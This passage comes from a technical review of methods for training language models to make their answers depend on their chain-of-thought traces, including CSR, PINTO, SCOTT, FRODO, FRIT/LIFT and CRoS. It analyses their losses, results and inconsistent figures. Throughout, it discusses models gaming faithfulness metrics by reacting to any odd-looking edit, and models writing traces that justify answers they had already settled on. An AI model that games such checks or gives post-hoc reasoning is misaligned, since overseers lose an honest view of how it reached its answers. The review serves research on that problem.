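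The KL term also doesn't specify which new answer the model should give. Suppose 40 is a third possible answer, and the original trace gives 12 a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each. If the altered trace lowers the probability of 12 to 0.05 and raises that of either 28 or 40 to 0.9, the KL term is 2.69 in both cases, even though only 28 follows from the plus sign. By contrast, the objective in *SCOTT* (2023) specifies the answer that the altered trace supports.

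Results for different values of λ fit the concern about pushing too hard. On GSM8K:

| λ | COS (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.2 | 81.1 |
| 0.3 | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 | 80.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | 80.3 |
| 0.8 | 83.2 | 79.1 |
| 1.0 | 78.9 | 76.8 |

Raising the penalty above 0.6 made both scores worse. The benefits begin well below 0.5, although the paper's text describes the gains there as minor. Of the failures it lists, 8.7% were cases in which an intervention made the answer distribution collapse and produced degenerate output, mostly in smaller models or after aggressive interventions.

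A bounded measure would remove the incentive to keep pushing the two distributions further apart. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and can't exceed 1. Between the second and third rows of the earlier table, they rise by only 0.09 and 0.05. On GSM8K, both did nearly as well as KL divergence. COS was 85.1 and accuracy 80.5% with KL, compared with 83.7 and 80.3% with Jensen–Shannon, and 82.4 and 80.1% with total variation. With reported margins of 2 to 3 points on each COS figure, these gaps may be noise. The main remaining argument for KL is that Akter and colleagues found it the most stable in preliminary experiments, although they give KL and Jensen–Shannon the same high stability rating in their results table.

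The paper also describes training the model towards equal probabilities for all answers after a broken trace. Uncertainty is arguably the most sensible response to "20 + 8 = 12". This training made answers more sensitive to the edits but reduced accuracy more than the KL term did. The paper gives no figures for this method.

### What the proofs assume

Two theorems accompany the method. One compares the KL shift under an edit with two older measures based on deleting words. If r is some part of the trace, the three measures are

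comprehensiveness = KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t without r))

sufficiency = KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, r))

counterfactual sensitivity = KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t′))

The theorem states that counterfactual sensitivity is on average at least as large as the other two, whichever part of the trace r is. It assumes the following:

- The edited words directly cause the answer.
- No other words in the trace depend on the edited ones.
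- The edit contradicts the smallest part of the trace that is sufficient for the answer and leaves everything else alone.

If the edited words already cause the answer, the model has much of the dependence that CSR is meant to create. The assumption that they do fails for a model that copies 12 from the last line about the crayons, since the sign has no effect on its answer. It is also unrealistic to assume that no other words depend on the edited ones, because later steps in step-by-step reasoning build on earlier ones, as 20 − 8 builds on 4 × 2 = 8.

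Even granting all this, the proof has a gap. Its argument is that an edit can move the answer's distribution arbitrarily far, but the theorem requires that the edit does move it at least as far as a deletion would. A measure that gives larger numbers also isn't necessarily more accurate.

According to the other theorem, CSR makes a model rely on its trace instead of on shortcuts, such as a keyword in the question that happens to predict the answer. The theorem assumes that the edits cover more than half of the reasoning operators, that editing the trace leaves the shortcut unaffected, and that λ is above some unspecified minimum. In the proof, the second assumption implies that the KL term puts no pressure on the shortcut. If that is right, nothing in the objective removes the shortcut, because the task loss still rewards any shortcut that leads to correct answers. The model could learn to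 react to broken traces and still use the keyword.

Akter and colleagues describe the theory as "guiding principles rather than formal guarantees in practice", but elsewhere in the paper they claim formal guarantees.

### Results on the trained tasks

The main comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and with a process reward model trained with a similar amount of compute. PubMedQA, in the last row, consists of questions about biomedical research.

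| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: CSR | COS: ordinary | COS: process reward model | COS: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3% | 80.5% | 22.4% | 52.3% | 85.1% |
| HotpotQA | 78.1% | 77.2% | 25.1% | 49.8% | 84.6% |
| ProofWriter | 76.8% | 76.1% | 19.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| PubMedQA | not given | 70.1% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 67.3% |

On the three datasets with both accuracy figures, CSR lowered accuracy by less than one point. On PubMedQA, its accuracy was 1.7 points below that of the process reward model. These losses are small compared with the large gains in COS, if COS measures what it is meant to measure.

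CSR also worked well with self-consistency, which samples several responses and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, self-consistency raised the CSR model's accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% and the ordinary model's from 81.3% to 84.1%.

Full CSR computes a second set of probabilities for every example, which increased training time on HotpotQA by 92.5%. Two shortcuts cut the increase to 8.7%. With a warm start, training uses the task loss alone at first and adds the KL term later. With a token subset, the KL term applies only to the last 30% of the operators and the numbers or words they act on. The shortcuts lowered COS only from 81.2% to 80.5%. But the token subset, like the editor, concentrates training on the end of the trace, so a high COS may mostly reflect sensitivity to the last few operations.

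Akter and colleagues report that CSR needs almost no extra memory, because the program doesn't store the intermediate values from the pass over the broken trace. This is puzzling because the program needs those values to train the model's response to that trace, so it must either store or recompute them. If it does neither, the KL term can only change how the model responds to the original trace.

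### Tricks, paraphrases and unfamiliar edits

A model could easily get a high COS in the wrong way, by learning to change its answer whenever its trace looks odd or to treat plus signs as suspect. The paper's anti-gaming test compares different sources of edits. On GSM8K, COS was 71.3% with a fixed set of swaps, 82.1% with a more diverse set and 85.1% with the learned editor. Akter and colleagues rate the three sources' resistance to gaming as low, medium and high, respectively.

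Little evidence supports the ratings. The test doesn't measure gaming separately, and a model that had learned a successful trick would also get a high COS. The paper also reports that random operator swaps, which should be harder to game, gave a COS of only 61.2%, lower than the fixed set, which makes the explanation even less likely.

Other experiments are better evidence against the crudest tricks, and they show that the model hadn't learned to change its answer after every alteration. Semantic Input Similarity (SIS) is the share of correctly answered questions whose answers survive a change that preserves meaning, such as a paraphrase. On HotpotQA, CSR raised SIS from 78.2% to 94.3% for paraphrases and from 71.4% to 91.8% for added distractors.

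CSR also raised COS for kinds of edits that it hadn't used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | COS: ordinary | COS: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic signs (GSM8K) | Comparison signs | 12.3% | 71.4% |
| Arithmetic signs (GSM8K) | "All" and "some" | 8.7% | 64.2% |
| Entity swaps (HotpotQA) | "Before" and "after" | 15.6% | 76.8% |
| Entity swaps (HotpotQA) | Causal connectives | 18.2% | 73.5% |

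These are the most encouraging results in the paper, because a model couldn't produce them just by distrusting plus signs. But the tests are still similar in kind to the training, since someone changes a word or symbol and the answer is supposed to change. A model that had learned to detect contradictions in a trace, and to switch answers when it found one, would pass these tests and also keep its answers under paraphrase.

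On new datasets, COS rose by 17 to 21 points, about a third of the gain on the tasks used for training. After training on GSM8K, it rose from 34.2% to 51.7% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 28.1% to 49.3% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Training on HotpotQA raised it from 23.8% to 41.2% on Natural Questions, and training on ProofWriter raised it from 19.4% to 38.7% on LogicNLI. These gains are still worthwhile, but about half or more of the correct answers survived a broken trace even after CSR.

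The abstract claims that CSR "transfers across model families" with 94.2–96.7% success. Akter and colleagues got this figure by reusing the same edits and verifiers on other models, including Mistral and Llama 3. It doesn't measure how much of its sensitivity a trained model keeps on new tasks.

CSR also worked less well where reasoning had no clear operators. On dialogue and short stories, COS rose by about 13 points, to 41.7% and 36.8% respectively. On PubMedQA, the editor needed lists of medical terms, causal verbs and phrases such as "supports" and "contradicts". COS was 67.3% with the full lists and 43.2% with medical terms alone. When a program found the operators without human help, 74.1% of its choices were right and COS was 58.9%. The January 2026 abstract describes CSR as a method for structured domains and includes an estimate that these make up 40–60% of high-stakes reasoning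 deployments.

### Where the answers did not move

The paper breaks down its GSM8K results by whether the edit hit something that mattered.

| Case | Share of examples | COS after CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Edit hits an operator that matters | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Edit hits an operator that doesn't matter | 15.2% | 47.3% |
| Another line of reasoning supports the answer | 4.7% | 52.1% |
| Original trace is already broken | 1.8% | 31.2% |

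A low score in the second row is the right result, because a model that follows its reasoning should keep its answer when an operator has no bearing on it. Akter and colleagues instead treat the low scores in all of the last three rows as failures of CSR. The CSR model changed its answer in 47.3% of the second-row cases, which is what one would expect from a model that reacts to broken-looking steps regardless of their role in the argument. This is some of the best evidence in the paper against the claim that CSR produces genuine dependence on reasoning, though the paper doesn't draw that conclusion.

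CSR was also less effective on chains of more than eight steps. In a long problem, one early swap may not undermine the conclusion, especially when later lines still state the old results. On GSM8K, making two edits instead of one raised COS from 82.3% to 85.1%, but with five or more edits it fell to 81.6%.

Verifier errors did less damage. GSM8K COS was 85.1% with a rule-based verifier that was correct on 94.2% of the edits it accepted, and 71.8% with a simple pattern-matcher that was correct on 61.3%. This is reassuring for anyone without a good verifier, but it also shows that COS stays high when many of the training edits haven't broken the trace, which again suggests that the model may be learning to react to edits in general.

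### Figures that don't agree

The paper's numbers have problems that go beyond the choice of metric. Several quantities have different values in different places.

| Quantity | One value | Another value |
|---|---|---|
| COS on GSM8K, Llama-2-13B without CSR | 22.4% | 15.7% |
| COS on HotpotQA without CSR | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| COS on HotpotQA with CSR | 84.6% | 80.5% (with shortcuts), 81.2% (without) |
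| COS on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, with CSR | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Failures due to incoherent traces | 24.7% | 28.4% |

Successive drafts or different test settings may explain some of this. But the paper's HotpotQA results are said to use the less resource-intensive variant unless otherwise stated, and the headline figure is higher than the figure for either variant in the comparison of the two. The two figures for incoherent traces come from different samples of failures, and the categories in the smaller sample add up to 116.5%. The abstract reports gains of "up to 70 percentage points", but the largest gain in the main results is 62.7 points. Only the lower GSM8K baseline of 15.7% gives a gain close to 70.

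The breakdown by type of edit doesn't match the GSM8K total either. Weighting the four COS values by the frequency of each type gives about 80.0%, not 85.1%. The frequencies may include questions that the model got wrong, which COS leaves out, so this isn't necessarily an error.

The evidence that CSR works better on larger models is weak. Akter and colleagues cite gains of 15.4 COS points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.6 for a 70-billion-parameter one, a difference of only 2.2 points. Both figures come from a table of prompting results, in which the models received CSR-style instructions but no CSR training, so the results can't show how the training objective behaves at scale.

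The accuracy baseline is also worth checking. Akter and colleagues report 81.3% on GSM8K after fine-tuning Llama-2-13B for three passes over the data with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% on the same dataset in experiments by Bao and colleagues. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems would certainly help, and the two teams set up their tests differently, but 81.3% still looks high for this model. An independent run could settle the question quickly. The September 2025 text includes only short code excerpts, and no outside replication of CSR appears to be public.

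## Teaching the answer to follow an altered trace

The KL penalty that Akter and colleagues use trains the model away from its original answer without specifying what it should output instead. Three earlier methods, PINTO, SCOTT and FRODO, train the model either to become unsure when the trace is altered or to give the answer that the altered trace supports. They date from 2022 to 2024 and train models with at most 7 billion parameters.

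### One altered trace, three targets

Take the crayons problem again, with 12, 28 and 40 as the only possible answers. The original trace leads to 12. The altered trace reads 20 + 8 = 28, so Jessie has 28 dollars left. After the original trace, the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. A developer could train its response to the altered trace with any of these losses:

- Move away: −KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t′))
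- Become unsure: −Σ u(a) log p(a | q, t′), summed over a, where u gives 12 a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each
- Give the implied answer: −log p(28 | q, t′)

The table shows the loss for five possible responses. Lower is better, but only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Response to the altered trace | Probability of 12 / 28 / 40 | Move away | Become unsure | Give the implied answer |
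|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 12 | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3.00 |
| Leans towards 12 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Has no preference | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | −0.70 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Switches to 28 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | −2.46 | 2.42 | 0.11 |
| Switches to 40 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | −2.46 | 2.42 | 3.00 |

Rewarding the model for moving away from 12 gives 40 the same reward as 28, so it teaches the model to react to the altered trace but not to follow its reasoning. The unsure target is a bad fit here because it penalises switching to 28 more than keeping 12, which would teach the model to distrust a trace that argues clearly for 28. It makes more sense when the altered trace is gibberish and supports no answer. Only the last target singles out 28, but it requires someone to write an altered trace that supports one definite answer. CSR's editor produces lines like "20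 + 8 = 12", which don't meet that requirement.

A model might also detect that the plus sign is wrong, since Jessie spent the 8 dollars, and still answer 12. All three losses penalise this, and the implied-answer loss does so most heavily. A developer who uses that loss is deciding that the answer should follow the trace even when the trace is wrong.

### Becoming unsure

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) splits the work between two models. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, writes the traces, guided by seven hand-written examples in its prompt. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, reads the traces and uses them to answer the questions. Training changes only T5-base.

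The writer isn't told which option is correct. For a question with five options, it writes five traces, each supporting a different option. Traces tend to give away an answer, so if the writer produced only one per question, it would already have chosen the answer and the answering model would only have to copy it. With one trace per option, the hope is that the writer produces accurate knowledge only for the correct one. The answering model scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, given the question, the list of options and that option's trace. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

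Writing t for the whole set of traces, a\* for the correct answer and t′ for the corrupted traces, the loss is

total loss = −log p(a\* | q, t) − Σ u(a) log p(a | q, t′), summed over a

u(a) = (1 − ε) × [a = a\*] + ε / number of options

The bracket equals 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other option. The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how unsure the model should be. With five options and ε = 0.5, the target probability is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others.

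For each batch, the program randomly chooses how to corrupt the traces. It either hides them from the model completely, to simulate a model that ignores the trace, or replaces 30% of their tokens with random ones, to simulate a model that misreads it.

The correct answer keeps the highest target probability for every ε below 1. PINTO therefore trains the model to be less confident when it answers from the question, not to stop doing so, and a test that counts changed answers might not show any difference.

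Wang, Chan and colleagues measured faithfulness with LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability), a version of the simulator test that should discount traces that merely give away the answer. They compared PINTO with the same two-model system trained without the second term of the loss, and with a T5-base model that had no traces. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, OpenBookQA has four and QASC has eight.

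| Dataset | Accuracy: no traces | Accuracy: standard loss | Accuracy: PINTO | LAS: standard loss | LAS: PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68% | 59.48% | 61.67% | 18.75 | 24.22 |
| StrategyQA | 58.12% | 57.11% | 60.87% | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85% | 56.65% | 58.85% | 17.03 | 18.02 |
| QASC | 35.58% | 37.50% | 37.82% | 37.91 | 38.98 |

PINTO improved both scores everywhere, though often by very little. It also did better than the standard loss, by 0.3 to 3.9 points, across five pairings in which the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

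A stress test shows more clearly how much the answers depended on the traces. The researchers had GPT-NeoX write traces for a different, randomly chosen question while keeping the original options, then gave these traces to the answering model. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 under the standard loss. The paper counts this as a success, but although the drops are about three and four times as large, they are small in absolute terms. With traces written for the wrong question, PINTO still got about 59% of CommonsenseQA right, almost exactly what T5-base scored with no traces. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall the model seems to have kept answering mostly from the question.

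The type of corruption also mattered. Hiding the traces alone lowered LAS relative to the standard loss on three of the four datasets, while scrambling them alone raised it on three of the four. The drop from hiding isn't surprising, since a model can learn to be less confident when there is no trace without learning anything about what traces mean.

### Giving the answer that the trace supports

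SCOTT, which shares two researchers with PINTO, uses a single model both to write the trace and to answer. This student is T5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, and it learns from traces by a larger teacher, again GPT-NeoX. For each question, the teacher writes a trace t for the correct answer a\*. It also gets a randomly chosen wrong answer a′, presented as if it were correct, and writes a trace t′ to justify it. The student's loss is the sum of two parts:

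factual loss = −log p(t | q) − log p(a\* | q, t)

counterfactual loss = −log p(a′ | q, t′)

The counterfactual loss covers only the answer, so the student learns what to answer when given a misleading trace but doesn't learn to write such traces.

This penalizes a student that ignores the trace. Such a student is trained on the same question with two different answers, so it can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per answer. A student that follows the trace can achieve a loss close to zero. Wang and colleagues, who use the same kind of loss in CASE, prove a more general version of this argument.

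SCOTT labels its training examples, which weakens the pressure to follow the trace. To avoid confusing the student, the researchers put a keyword at the start of the input and the output that marks each example as factual or counterfactual. On a yes/no question, the counterfactual answer is the opposite of the correct one, so the student could work out the correct answer from the question, flip it whenever the label is "counterfactual", and reach zero loss without reading the trace. With five options, the label rules out only the correct answer, so a student that ignores the trace still has a loss of at least log 4, about 1.39, on each counterfactual example. Even then, the student might learn to follow traces only on examples labeled counterfactual.

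The method depends on traces that really do support their answers, and ordinary ones often don't. Of 100 traces that GPT-3 wrote in a pilot study, 37% failed to justify the answer. SCOTT's researchers therefore changed how the teacher picks each token:

token score = log p(token | q, a\*) + log [p(token | q, a\*) / p(token | q, a′)]

The second term favours tokens that become more likely when the teacher is given the correct answer. An empty string can replace a′. For counterfactual traces, the wrong answer replaces the correct one. One StrategyQA question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The teacher wrote that the back is not a fruit when it used ordinary decoding, but with the new scoring it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain. Human judges found that 63% of the new traces supported their answers, up from 48%, although the judges agreed with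 each other only fairly well.

The teacher wrote all these traces to justify an answer it already had, so the student learns to write justifications too. SCOTT can make the student's answer depend on such a trace, but it doesn't make the trace a record of how the answer was found.

*SCOTT* reports that the counterfactual loss raised simulatability and left accuracy about the same on four sets of commonsense and fact-checking questions. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in the students' own traces with random ones, students trained with the counterfactual loss lost more accuracy than those trained without it. This held on CREAK, where every answer is true or false and students could have learned to flip their answers on seeing the label. Their larger loss of accuracy means they can't have learned only that.

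Students trained with the counterfactual loss also gained more accuracy from repaired traces, which the teacher had written knowing the correct answer. This is useful to a developer who wants to fix a wrong answer by editing the reasoning. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because many of these traces state or strongly imply the answer, which a student can copy.

A student trained on human-written traces without the counterfactual loss was slightly more accurate than the rest, but on CommonsenseQA it lost only 1.1 points when half of its trace was replaced with noise. Learning to imitate the traces had evidently not taught it to use them. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three ways of fine-tuning the model left its faithfulness score on algebra problems between 0.60 and 0.65, compared with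 0.64 before. On LogiQA, the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.49, compared with 0.40 before, so one of the three methods did help there.

Bigger students were more accurate but less faithful, with or without the counterfactual loss, although the loss improved faithfulness at every size. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in much larger models.

### What models do with a swapped trace

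Paul and colleagues published FRODO in 2024, together with a mediation analysis of twelve models. They measured the indirect effect by swapping the trace and the direct effect by swapping the question. They used 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 about causal understanding. The table shows some of the results with traces by GPT-4, as drops in accuracy in points.

| Model | StrategyQA: indirect | StrategyQA: direct | GSM8K: indirect | GSM8K: direct |
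|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B with examples in the prompt | 24.9 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

The three Llama 2 rows share a base model but have very different results. On GSM8K, adding examples to the prompt increased the influence of the trace by about two-thirds, while the chat version's answers depended heavily on the question and hardly at all on the trace. Paul and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback discourages faithful reasoning. The other rows don't support this well, because ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna also had such training, and on GSM8K their indirect effects are far larger than their direct ones.

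The indirect effect can also depend on who wrote the trace. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 with its own traces but 2.6 with GPT-4's. On GSM8K, the two figures were nearly equal, at 56.3 and 57.8.

Swapping the trace had less effect when the reasoning was longer. On GSM8K problems with two steps, it lowered ChatGPT's score by 65.6 points and Llama-3-70B's by 66.9. With six steps, the drops were 21 and 37.5 points. With seven, ChatGPT's score fell by 25 points and Llama-3-70B's did not fall, though a sample of 300 problems probably includes few that long.

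Paul and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their traces, but some of what they count as failure looks like good judgment. One question asks whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In the altered trace, the party is registered in the USA and people living in England can vote in American elections. Llama-3-70B followed the trace and answered yes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT correctly answered no, but the researchers marked both as wrong. On maths problems too, GPT-4 tended to treat the altered steps as mistakes and continue with correct ones.

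The scores also depend on how well a model does to begin with, because accuracy that is already low can't fall much. None of the models showed a large indirect effect on the causal questions, and the paper's explanation is that many of them were close to guessing.

### FRODO

FRODO uses one small model to write the trace and another to answer. The writer first learns to imitate GPT-3's traces. DPO then trains it to prefer a correct trace t to a bad one t′:

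writer's loss = −log σ(f(t) − f(t′)), where f(t) = β log [p(t | q) / p₀(t | q)]

Here p₀ is the writer before this stage, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A large model supplies the bad traces, some of which lead to a different answer and some of which are irrelevant. This loss rewards correct reasoning but does not directly affect whether an answer depends on that reasoning.

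The answering module learns from a weighted sum of three losses:

- Task loss: −log p(a\* | q, t)
- Counterfactual loss: −log p(a′ | q, t′)
- Margin loss: max(0, 1 − [s(a\* | q, t) − s(a\* | q, t′)])

The counterfactual loss is the same as SCOTT's. In the margin loss, s is the model's raw score for an answer. Paul and colleagues print this loss with a plus sign in place of the first minus sign, which would penalise a wide gap between the two scores. They say they want to widen the gap, so the plus sign is probably a mistake.

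The margin loss is a move-away target with a limit. It reaches zero once the altered trace lowers the correct answer's score by 1, so it does not reward a larger drop. CSR's KL term has no such limit. The counterfactual loss specifies where the probability should go, so FRODO, which uses both losses, combines two of the three targets.

The researchers compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on traces, which also used two models. QuaRel, in the third column, contains two-option questions about physical relationships, such as whether scratching carpet generates more heat than scratching skin.

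| Base model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770 million) | 63.6% → 68.4% | 77.7% → 83.4% | 65.5% → 70.2% | 59.4% → 64.2% |
| T5-3B | 65.1% → 82.1% | 84.2% → 93.5% | 73.3% → 80.1% | 72.0% → 75.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.4% → 81.5% | 68.4% → 73.5% | 62.8% → 71.4% | 54.6% → 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 81.9% | 70.8% → 78.2% | 83.5% → 84.9% | 70.1% → 72.3% |

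Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, which is unusual for a method that aims at faithfulness. On T5-large, removing the counterfactual loss lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the margin loss and 1.9 for the writer's DPO training. So the two losses that tie the answer to the trace each contributed more than the DPO training, which improves the trace itself.

The 17-point gain for T5-3B on StrategyQA may be overstated because the baseline seems low. It scored 65.1% on StrategyQA after training on that dataset, but 67.6% after training on OpenBookQA. In the same part of the comparison, SCOTT scored 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, below ordinary fine-tuning on both. SCOTT's own experiments showed no such loss of accuracy, but they used traces from GPT-NeoX, a weaker model than GPT-3.

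For faithfulness, the paper reports a much higher LAS on StrategyQA than SCOTT or ordinary fine-tuning, though the formula it gives for LAS doesn't adjust for traces that reveal the answer. The paper also uses GPT-4's traces to measure the controlled indirect effect, which with T5-3B was 39.9 points on StrategyQA and 31.2 on QuaRel, compared with 32.2 and 29.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. The counterfactual loss accounted for the largest part of the gain.

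These gains may have less to do with faithfulness than they seem to, because FRODO is more accurate and so has more accuracy to lose. Dividing each drop by the model's accuracy on its own traces gives 49% for both methods on StrategyQA, and 33% for FRODO against 35% for ordinary fine-tuning on QuaRel. The comparison is rough, because accuracy with GPT-4's original traces may have been different. If it was similar, a swapped trace overturned about the same share of correct answers with or without FRODO.

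### Two modules or one model

In PINTO and FRODO, one model writes the trace and another answers. If the answering model follows every trace it receives, true or false, that shows it uses its input. It doesn't show that a model which writes a trace and then answers will use what it wrote. A model that does both may settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a trace to fit, and training a separate model to follow traces doesn't change that.

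The same thing can happen inside a pipeline without the tests detecting it. Suppose FRODO's writer already has the answer to a question about Vulcan, writes two sentences that justify it and ends with "so the answer is no". The answering module then copies "no". Swapping the trace changes the answer, and a simulator can predict it perfectly, but neither test checks whether the two sentences affected the writer's choice. Paul and colleagues found something similar in their baseline, where GPT-3's traces for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer and the fine-tuned models learned to copy it.

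Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of FRODO, that it mainly improves the consistency of the pipeline and doesn't make one model depend on its own trace. They add that the answering module can still see the question, so it can answer without using the trace. The same is true of PINTO. A pipeline could rule this out by hiding the question from the answering module, which would make p(a | q, t) = p(a | t) true by design. One of PINTO's baselines did this partially, by dropping the question at random during training. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA held up at 59.64%. On StrategyQA, though, it fell from 57.11% to 51.45%, close to guessing on yes/no questions, evidently because the traces alone didn't contain enough information to answer them.

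Consistency in a pipeline is still useful, because if the answer follows the trace, a person can correct the trace, whoever wrote it, and get a corrected answer. SCOTT comes closest to the harder goal, because its student writes the trace and answers with the same parameters, and the damage test used the student's own traces. But the teacher wrote every trace used in training, including the altered ones, so the student practised following the teacher's reasoning. The damage test put random noise in half the tokens, which can show only that the student's own reasoning has some effect on the answer.

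## Rewarding traces whose steps change the answer

PINTO, SCOTT and FRODO teach a model what to answer given a trace. A developer can also train how the model writes the trace, p(t | q). The model writes its own traces, a program alters each one to check whether the answer depends on it, and training makes the traces that pass more likely. A changed answer is hard to interpret, though. The model may have relied on the altered step, or it may have been so unsure that any alteration would have changed its answer.

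### FRIT

*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train models to prefer traces in which every step is important to the answer. To test a step, a program replaces it with an unrelated statement from a collection of 250,000 facts and 100,000 simple sums. The statement is reworded to match the style of the original step. The model then regenerates the rest of the trace and the answer. If the answer changes, the step counts as important.

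The program builds the preferred trace by testing each step in order and keeping the important ones. When it finds an unimportant step, it deletes that step and everything after it. The model rewrites the deleted part until it reaches its original answer, and testing resumes. The rejected trace is the model's first attempt with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Both traces end in the same answer, so the pair doesn't directly favour correct answers.

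The rejected traces are too easy to spot. In a rejected trace for the crayons problem, the steps might be that Jessie has 20 dollars, that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and that Jessie therefore has 12 dollars left. A model can learn to avoid such traces without learning anything about which steps its answer depends on.

Training ran for three rounds of 480 questions each. Each round used new pairs, because a step that affected the old model's answer may not affect the updated model's. The table shows results before and after FRIT. "Important steps" is the average share of steps in a trace that pass the replacement test.

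| Dataset | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: important steps | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: important steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.0% → 42.6% | 63.2% → 66.6% | 91.4% → 96.0% | 32.9% → 33.6% |
| SVAMP | 82.0% → 82.2% | 43.9% → 45.4% | 95.5% → 96.0% | 26.9% → 27.3% |
| StrategyQA | 27.4% → 29.8% | 83.9% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 50.0% | 39.6% → 41.1% |

All six faithfulness scores rose, but only Mistral's gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than its margin of error. The scores are also quite noisy because the models sampled their text with some randomness. A model that gets only 35% of GSM8K right would often change its answer on a second attempt even if its trace had not been edited. The 27.4% accuracy on yes/no questions is far below what guessing should achieve. This could happen if the separate language model that judged whether two answers were the same often failed to match equivalent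 answers, which would also raise the count of important steps.

### LIFT

The current version of the paper, renamed LIFT, keeps the collection of facts but changes most of the rest. The replacement statement must now contradict the original step, and a graded score replaces the yes-or-no test. The score measures how much the answer's log-probability drops when the program replaces a step. In the main version of this score, the model rewrites everything after the replaced step. Instead of using DPO pairs, LIFT fine-tunes the model on altered traces, with a weighted loss on the text after the altered step and a term for the correct answer. This trains the model to write later steps that follow from an earlier one, even when the earlier one is false. SCOTT and FRODO don't train this link between steps, because their counterfactual losses cover only the final answer.

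Swaroop and colleagues tried three weights for the answer term on Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and reported each model's average score and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Weight on the correct answer | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 / 24.1% | 3.14 / 39.2% | 1.40 / 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 / 43.3% | 1.81 / 81.7% | 1.36 / 85.8% |
| 1 (default) | 1.72 / 40.8% | 1.33 / 86.7% | 1.12 / 90.0% |

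A score of 3.14 means that altering a step typically makes the answer about 23 times less likely, and a score of 1.33 means about four times less likely. The first version of the paper suggested that better accuracy was an "emergent property" of greater faithfulness, but the second describes a trade-off between them. Even at the default weight, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 41%, compared with 50% for a version fine-tuned for accuracy alone, though the paper reports no significant change.

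Part of the trade-off may come from the score itself, because a model that has lost some of its arithmetic ability can't recover from a false step, so its answer changes more when someone alters the trace. Qwen3-8B's score of 3.14 may reflect this lost ability as much as any new reliance on reasoning.

Two other measures also improved under LIFT, one that keeps the later steps as they were and one that deletes them. The training didn't target either measure, so this is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the change is desirable. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral, and it states that funerals are sombre and raves are not. Before training, making a step false had no effect on Qwen3-4B's answer. Afterwards, making any one of the three steps false made the correct answer about 20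 times less likely, even though the question still contained the relevant facts.

### A bonus inside GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the same idea becomes a bonus on top of the outcome reward. In October 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, proposed a bonus that depends on the order of the steps. A program splits the trace at its line breaks, shuffles the lines twice and compares the probability of the answer before and after:

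F = log p₀(a | q, t) − average of log p₀(a | q, t shuffled)

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and log p₀ is the average log-probability it gives each token of the answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original trace and 0.3 and 0.6 after the two shuffled traces, F is 0.75. Traces with fewer than four lines don't get a score.

The program then ranks the correct responses to a question by F. The highest gets ρ = 1, the lowest gets ρ = −1, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. The reward is

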